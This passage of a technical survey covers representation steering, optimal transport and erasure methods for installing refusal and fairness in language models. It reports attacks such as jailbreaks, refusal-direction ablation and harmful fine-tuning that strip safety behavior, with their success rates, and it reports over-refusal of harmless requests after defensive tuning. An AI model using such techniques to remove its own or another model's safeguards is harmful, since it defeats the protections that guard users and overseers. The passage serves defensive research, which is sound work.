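In the learning-rate study, Rosati and colleagues also try to slow training directly by increasing the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent diverges if its steps are too large for the steepest curvature, and steps small enough to be stable make slow progress in flatter directions, as in the example with variances of 100 and 1. They increase the curvature by changing the weights in a way that preserves the model's function, which an attacker can also do to speed up recovery. When they applied a large enough change to a Llama model with its biology knowledge unlearned, fine-tuning made the model's general performance collapse at every learning rate they tried.

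They prove that the change can raise the curvature as far as the defender likes, under conditions on how the network's weight matrices align. They combine this with classical results that give a number of updates sufficient at a given curvature, but not a minimum that every attack needs. They also prove that an attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training by enlarging the model, both against their own method and against a broad class of similar ones. The extra resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size.

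## Can either method install a safety behavior that lasts?

Erasure removes information from a representation, but a developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests has to add or preserve a behavior. Transport can do this by moving the representations that lead to unwanted behavior onto the distribution of those that lead to the wanted behavior, as in the earlier experiment with toxic text. The resulting behavior may last on inputs unlike those used to fit the method, after someone edits the model's representations, or after someone retrains its weights, and a method can succeed in one of these cases but fail in the others.

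### Steering as transport

The most common way to steer a model, adding the difference between two class means, is a special case of the transport map between Gaussians, T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁). If both classes have the same covariance Σ, the matrix A simplifies to

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2) = Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I

and the map becomes

T(x) = x + (m₂ − m₁)

The classes don't have to be Gaussian. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, the shift is the gradient of a convex function, so it is the optimal transport map by Brenier's theorem.

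When the spreads differ, the shift puts many source vectors where target vectors are rare. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed in both classes, with standard deviation 2 in the source class and 1 in the target class. After the shift, 32% of the source vectors lie more than two target standard deviations from the target mean, compared with 5% of the target vectors. The later layers then receive values that were rare in training.

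If a model's decision to refuse depends only on the representations being matched, then matching their distributions, exactly or approximately, guarantees a minimum refusal rate. Suppose the model refuses a share r of some reference requests, and steering brings the representations of other harmful requests to within total variation distance ε of the reference ones. The model then refuses at least a share r − ε of the steered requests. With r = 98% and ε = 0.05, it refuses at least 93%. As with erasure, the representations have to include every token the later layers can read. Matching only means and covariances puts no limit on ε.

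If the reference requests are harmless ones that the model normally answers, an exact match makes the model answer the steered requests just as often. Installing refusal therefore requires reference requests that the model refuses.

### Activation Transport and cluster-based steering

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, adjust the spread as well as the mean. Their method, Linear-AcT, treats every coordinate separately. It sorts the coordinate's values in source and target examples, pairs them by rank, and fits a line by least squares:

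minimize Σᵢ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)²

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest source and target values. The best slope ω is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, times the correlation between the sorted values. (The paper's printed formula divides by the target's variance where it should divide by the source's.) If the two distributions have the same shape, the correlation is one and the line is the exact transport map for that coordinate.

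The method fits the maps layer by layer, as concept scrubbing does. A strength parameter λ sets how far each value moves from its original position toward its destination, as in geometric repair. When the goal is to reduce a behavior, the method doesn't change values outside the range of the source examples, because a map fitted to a few hundred examples is unreliable there.

Matching each coordinate's mean and spread doesn't match the joint distribution, for the same reason that repairing attributes one at a time doesn't. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that treating coordinates as independent is a simplification to save memory and computation.

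Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, address a different weakness, which is that one map may not suit every input. Harmful requests, for instance, form clusters by topic. Their method, CHaRS, divides the source and target vectors into clusters with centers aᵢ and bⱼ, and uses optimal transport to decide what weight Pᵢⱼ to give each pairing. It then moves each vector by a weighted average of the shifts between paired centers:

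x + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aᵢ), where wᵢⱼ(x) is proportional to Pᵢⱼ k(x, aᵢ)

The function k is larger when x is closer to aᵢ, so nearby clusters count more. With one cluster per class, this is the ordinary difference of means.

CHaRS assumes equal covariances within each pair of clusters. Allowing each cluster its own variances didn't help, possibly because there were too few examples to estimate them. CHaRS also averages the shifts, so it doesn't generally reproduce the target distribution. In the earlier example with four clusters, each of the men's points is equally far from both of the women's, so the pairing weights are equal. The average shift then moves the men's points toward (0, 0), where the women have no points.

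Both groups tested their methods with 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table gives the percentage of continuations that an automatic classifier rated toxic.

| Experiment | Model | Unsteered | Mean shift | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 | – |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 | – |
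| Abdullaev and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | 2.93 | – | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Abdullaev and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 4.80 | – | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Abdullaev and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 3.43 | – | 1.80 | 1.03 |

Adjusting the spread as well as the mean reduced toxicity no more than shifting the mean alone. It helped slightly on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, where the Llama model's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 32.9% with the mean shift and to 33.2% with Linear-AcT. The clearest benefit was that the right strength became predictable. When Rodríguez and colleagues made a model write about one of seven chosen concepts, Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1 (full transport), while the mean shift needed about 2.5.

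CHaRS reduced toxicity further in all three models. Abdullaev and colleagues' table shows small losses in general ability relative to Linear-AcT, although they write that there were none. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 51.8% to 50.7%, and Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.32 to 9.85. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from a stronger intervention. CHaRS also weakened refusal more effectively than a single shift did, so whoever applies steering can use it to weaken a safety behavior as well as strengthen one.

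### An exact guarantee about decisions

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, prove a result about decisions instead of representations. They consider a classifier h that sees a person's features X and group A, and predicts an outcome Y, such as whether the person is qualified. A cost-sensitive risk charges different amounts for different mistakes, according to a table of costs C. Let h*_C be the classifier with the lowest expected cost. They call a distribution D ideal if

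Δ(h*_C, D) = 0 for every C

where Δ is a chosen measure of unfairness. For equal opportunity, Δ is the difference between the groups in how often qualified people get a positive prediction.

The definition covers only classifiers that minimize some cost function. If every classifier had to be fair, the groups would need nearly identical distributions. Total repair produces such distributions, and Sharma and colleagues want to avoid them.

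The theorems assume that X is Gaussian (or log-normal) within each combination of outcome and group. For a single Gaussian feature, let μ₁ₐ and σ₁ₐ be the mean and standard deviation for qualified people in group a, μ₀ₐ and σ₀ₐ the same for unqualified people, and q₁ₐ and q₀ₐ their shares of the population. The distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if these three quantities are the same in both groups:

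(μ₁ₐ − μ₀ₐ)/σ₁ₐ, σ₁ₐ/σ₀ₐ and q₁ₐ/q₀ₐ

One group's distribution is then a shifted and stretched copy of the other's. The paper states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, though a mirror image would also work. With several features, the corresponding condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For example, suppose half of each group is qualified. In one group, unqualified people average 400 points on a test and qualified people average 500, both with a standard deviation of 50. In the other, the averages are 500 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. If wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, the best cutoffs are 450 and 600, and each cutoff accepts 84% of the qualified people in its group. Weighting the mistakes differently moves the cutoffs but keeps the groups' acceptance rates equal. A score above 650 is more than 500 times as common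 in the second group, so you can infer a lot about someone's group from their score. The decisions are still exactly fair, so a guarantee about outputs doesn't require erasure.

If a distribution isn't ideal, Sharma and colleagues look for the ideal one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The problem is convex and can be solved efficiently when the share of qualified people is already equal across groups and only the disadvantaged group's distribution may change. When every group's distribution may change, the problem is not convex, and they search over a grid of values in the case of one feature.

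They also bound what happens when the classifier that is best on the ideal distribution D̃ meets the original data D:

unfairness on D ≤ √(8 · KL(D̃ ‖ D))

This bound can fail for small groups, because the divergence weights each group by its size and the unfairness measure doesn't. Suppose the qualified members of one group make up 1% of the data, and reaching the ideal distribution shifts only their scores, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The bound is then 0.02, but the shift can change their acceptance rate by up to 0.04.

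In a test on the web biographies, Sharma and colleagues moved a Llama model's representations toward ideal means and covariances. The gender gap in recognizing people's jobs fell in every profession, and in many it was no larger than with LEACE or MiMiC. Accuracy was similar across the three methods, at 77% to 79%. The theorem doesn't cover this test directly, since real representations aren't exactly Gaussian and a trained job classifier only approximates the one with the lowest loss.

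Whether a comparable guarantee exists for refusal is an open question. Fairness requires equal rates, which a distribution can ensure whatever the rates are. Safety requires a high refusal rate on harmful requests and a low one on harmless requests. If the two kinds of request overlap in the representation, the best classifier depends on how heavily each error is weighted. Some weightings will make it answer harmful requests, and others will make it refuse harmless ones. It can decide correctly under every positive weighting only if the two distributions do not overlap at all, which is the opposite of what erasure aims for.

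Even with perfect separation, the guarantee would apply only to the classifier that minimizes the loss. A language model's later layers are fixed, and nothing ensures that they compute that classifier. Users can also write harmful requests designed to be misclassified, so harmful requests have no fixed distribution.

### Repairing hallucinations and unsafe answers

Two methods from late 2026 use transport to correct unwanted behavior while a model runs. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language models that describe objects that aren't in the image. Its method, ResOT, starts from 5,000 images, each with a faithful and a hallucinated description. It finds the main directions in which each set of representations varies, then subtracts from the hallucinated directions any part that lies within the faithful ones. In the small subspace that remains,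 it fits one Gaussian to each set and applies the transport map from hallucinated to faithful. A gate makes the correction larger when the current vector is more like the hallucinated examples.

Deleting these directions instead, as direction ablation would, can't reproduce the faithful distribution, because faithful representations also vary along them. In one experiment, 37.8% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image after deletion, 32.0% after matching only the means, and 29.2% after matching the covariances too. The covariances mattered here, unlike in the toxicity test. The choice of subspace mattered even more, since the same transport in a random subspace left the figure at 51.6%.

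In three models, ResOT reduced the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image from 51.4% to 29.2%, from 56.8% to 30.2%, and from 46.2% to 39.8%. A model can lower this share by mentioning fewer objects. GPT-4o graded the captions and rated the first model's as more accurate after ResOT but less detailed, with the detail score falling from 6.09 to 5.81. The other two models' captions became slightly more detailed, so a loss of detail doesn't explain the whole improvement.

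Like QLEACE, ResOT guarantees only that means and covariances match when the data aren't Gaussian. The main experiments cover a range of image benchmarks but don't test whether the repair survives attempts to undo it or later training.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) target safety directly in *TraceRouter++*. They first look for the layer where a model's attention starts to differ for harmful prompts. They then use a sparse autoencoder to pick out features that are more active on those prompts, and set the corresponding activations to zero to see which coordinates in later layers depend on them. The method replaces each value at those coordinates with the value of the same rank among safe examples and leaves all other coordinates unchanged.

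In the paper's measurements, this coordinate-by-coordinate approach left a mismatch of 0.11% for the individual coordinates and 33% for their joint distribution. A probe that combines coordinates could therefore probably still distinguish the steered activations from safe ones.

Shi and colleagues tested the method against several kinds of jailbreak, using AI judges to decide whether each attempt had failed. On average, the share of failed attempts rose from 63.2% to 99.5% for a Llama model and from 6.6% to 98.8% for a Mistral model. With LEACE, the share rose only to 69.0% for Llama and 21.2% for Mistral, which is unsurprising because erasure isn't designed to make a model refuse harmful requests more often.

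Transport contributed little to this result. An earlier version of the method, which suppressed the selected activations instead of transporting them, had already reached 99.2% and 97.8%, so most of the improvement evidently comes from finding the right activations. It is also unclear how much of the result reflects refusal, since the target consists of activations on safe inputs. A model that represents a harmful request as safe might answer it, and the attempt would still count as a failure if the answer contained nothing harmful. None of the listed evaluations involves retraining the model.

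### New inputs

A steering map is fitted to particular examples, and a jailbreak can move a request away from those examples in the representation space. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, try to reduce this problem by changing the training data. Their method, Concept Concentration, uses GPT-4o to rewrite the answers to 10,000 harmful requests. Before the refusal, each new answer includes reasoning about the request, the names of the concepts involved and a check of whether they are dangerous. The idea is that a model trained to name what is harmful will represent it more simply, so that a linear edit can find it.

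The researchers mixed these answers with 60,000 helpful ones and trained models with LoFiT and ReFT, two methods that learn small edits to a model's internal representations. They tried six kinds of jailbreak that differed from the training requests. The table gives the jailbreaks' average success rate.

| Model | Method | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | LoFiT | 44.9 | 10.4 |
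| Llama 3.1, 8B | ReFT | 44.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | LoFiT | 40.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | ReFT | 39.5 | 20.6 |

The Llama model's scores on mathematics and coding hardly changed. On a test designed to provoke refusals of harmless requests, the Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. Much of the benefit may come from reasoning in general, since an existing set of reasoning data reduced the Llama figure under LoFiT from 44.9% to 17.1%. Naming specific concepts still seems to help, because jailbreaks succeeded more often when the researchers replaced the concepts with one generic phrase.

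These results are stronger evidence for the value of the training data than for the theory of erasure. LoFiT and ReFT learn whatever edits produce the desired answers, and the main results don't combine the rewritten data with LEACE or any other eraser with a guarantee. In a plot of the trained model's representations, harmful and helpful prompts are further apart, which should help a model refuse but is not evidence of erasure.

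Yang and colleagues also state an impossibility theorem. Let r be an eraser whose only input is the representation X, and suppose it erases harmfulness perfectly, meaning that r(X) is independent of harmfulness. According to the theorem, if r isn't constant, its mean squared edit is larger than that of replacing every vector with the overall mean, which discards all the information in X.

The theorem is false as printed. A counterexample is a vector with two independent entries, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, where the first entry is the concept. Replacing every vector with the mean moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. Setting only the first entry to zero moves them by 1, and the result is independent of the concept and keeps the whole second entry. It is true that for some representations an eraser must discard everything, as with the single yes-or-no entry in the earlier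 discussion of perfect erasure. The theorem also doesn't apply to total repair, which uses the label. The version published in 2026, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still describes erasure without loss of benign abilities as infeasible in the general nonlinear setting.

A second result is meant to show that the training concentrates information about harmfulness in a linear subspace. Its formula covers only the covariance between the representation and the label, which is always a single vector when there are two classes, whatever the training. The formula also shows that this vector lines up with the weights of the model's concept classifier, but it doesn't rule out further nonlinear information about harmfulness elsewhere in the representation.

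### Edited representations

Someone with access to a model's internals can remove the refusal direction instead of searching for a jailbreak. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains models to withstand this. At each training step, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then updates the weights to make those answers less likely when the direction is removed, while an additional loss term preserves refusal in the unedited model.

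On a Gemma model with one billion parameters, direction ablation made 93% of harmful requests succeed before ART and 49% after it. Adding ART also improved two existing defenses. Ablation's success rate fell from 76% to 55% for TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and from 80% to 64% for SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

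The method can make a model refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. In one test, the Gemma model refused none of these requests before ART and 11% after. For the model with TAR, though, such refusals fell from 13.5% to 5%.

ART comes with no proof that it works against edits it didn't simulate. It trains against the removal of one direction at one layer at a time, but refusal can depend on several directions that partly replace each other. A success rate of about one half also leaves the model far from safe against someone who can edit it. Even so, ART is a direct attempt to make refusal survive linear erasure, unlike the transport methods above.

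### Retrained weights

Steering adds very little that an attacker would have to undo. A separate steering step is as easy to leave out as a separate eraser. A developer can merge a mean shift v into the next layer, but since

M(x + v) + b = Mx + (b + Mv)

the whole intervention then consists of one constant vector, Mv, which fine-tuning can cancel. Linear-AcT also rescales each coordinate, but as long as no slope is zero, this is as reversible as MiMiC's map. Being optimal transport makes an edit as small as possible on average, which has no bearing on how long it takes to reverse.

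ART changes the weights more extensively, but it was no better against retraining. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, it reduced the success rate of direction ablation from 99% to 65%, but the rate for harmful fine-tuning stayed about the same (76.8% compared with 76.6%). TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 50.4%, but ablation still succeeded 83% of the time. With both defenses, the rates were 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. These results cover only particular attacks, so like the slower recovery measured for DETER, they don't establish a minimum amount of retraining needed to undo the safety behavior.

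Kuo and colleagues think such defenses remain vulnerable because they make refusal harder to remove but leave the harmful knowledge in the model. An attacker then only has to elicit that knowledge.
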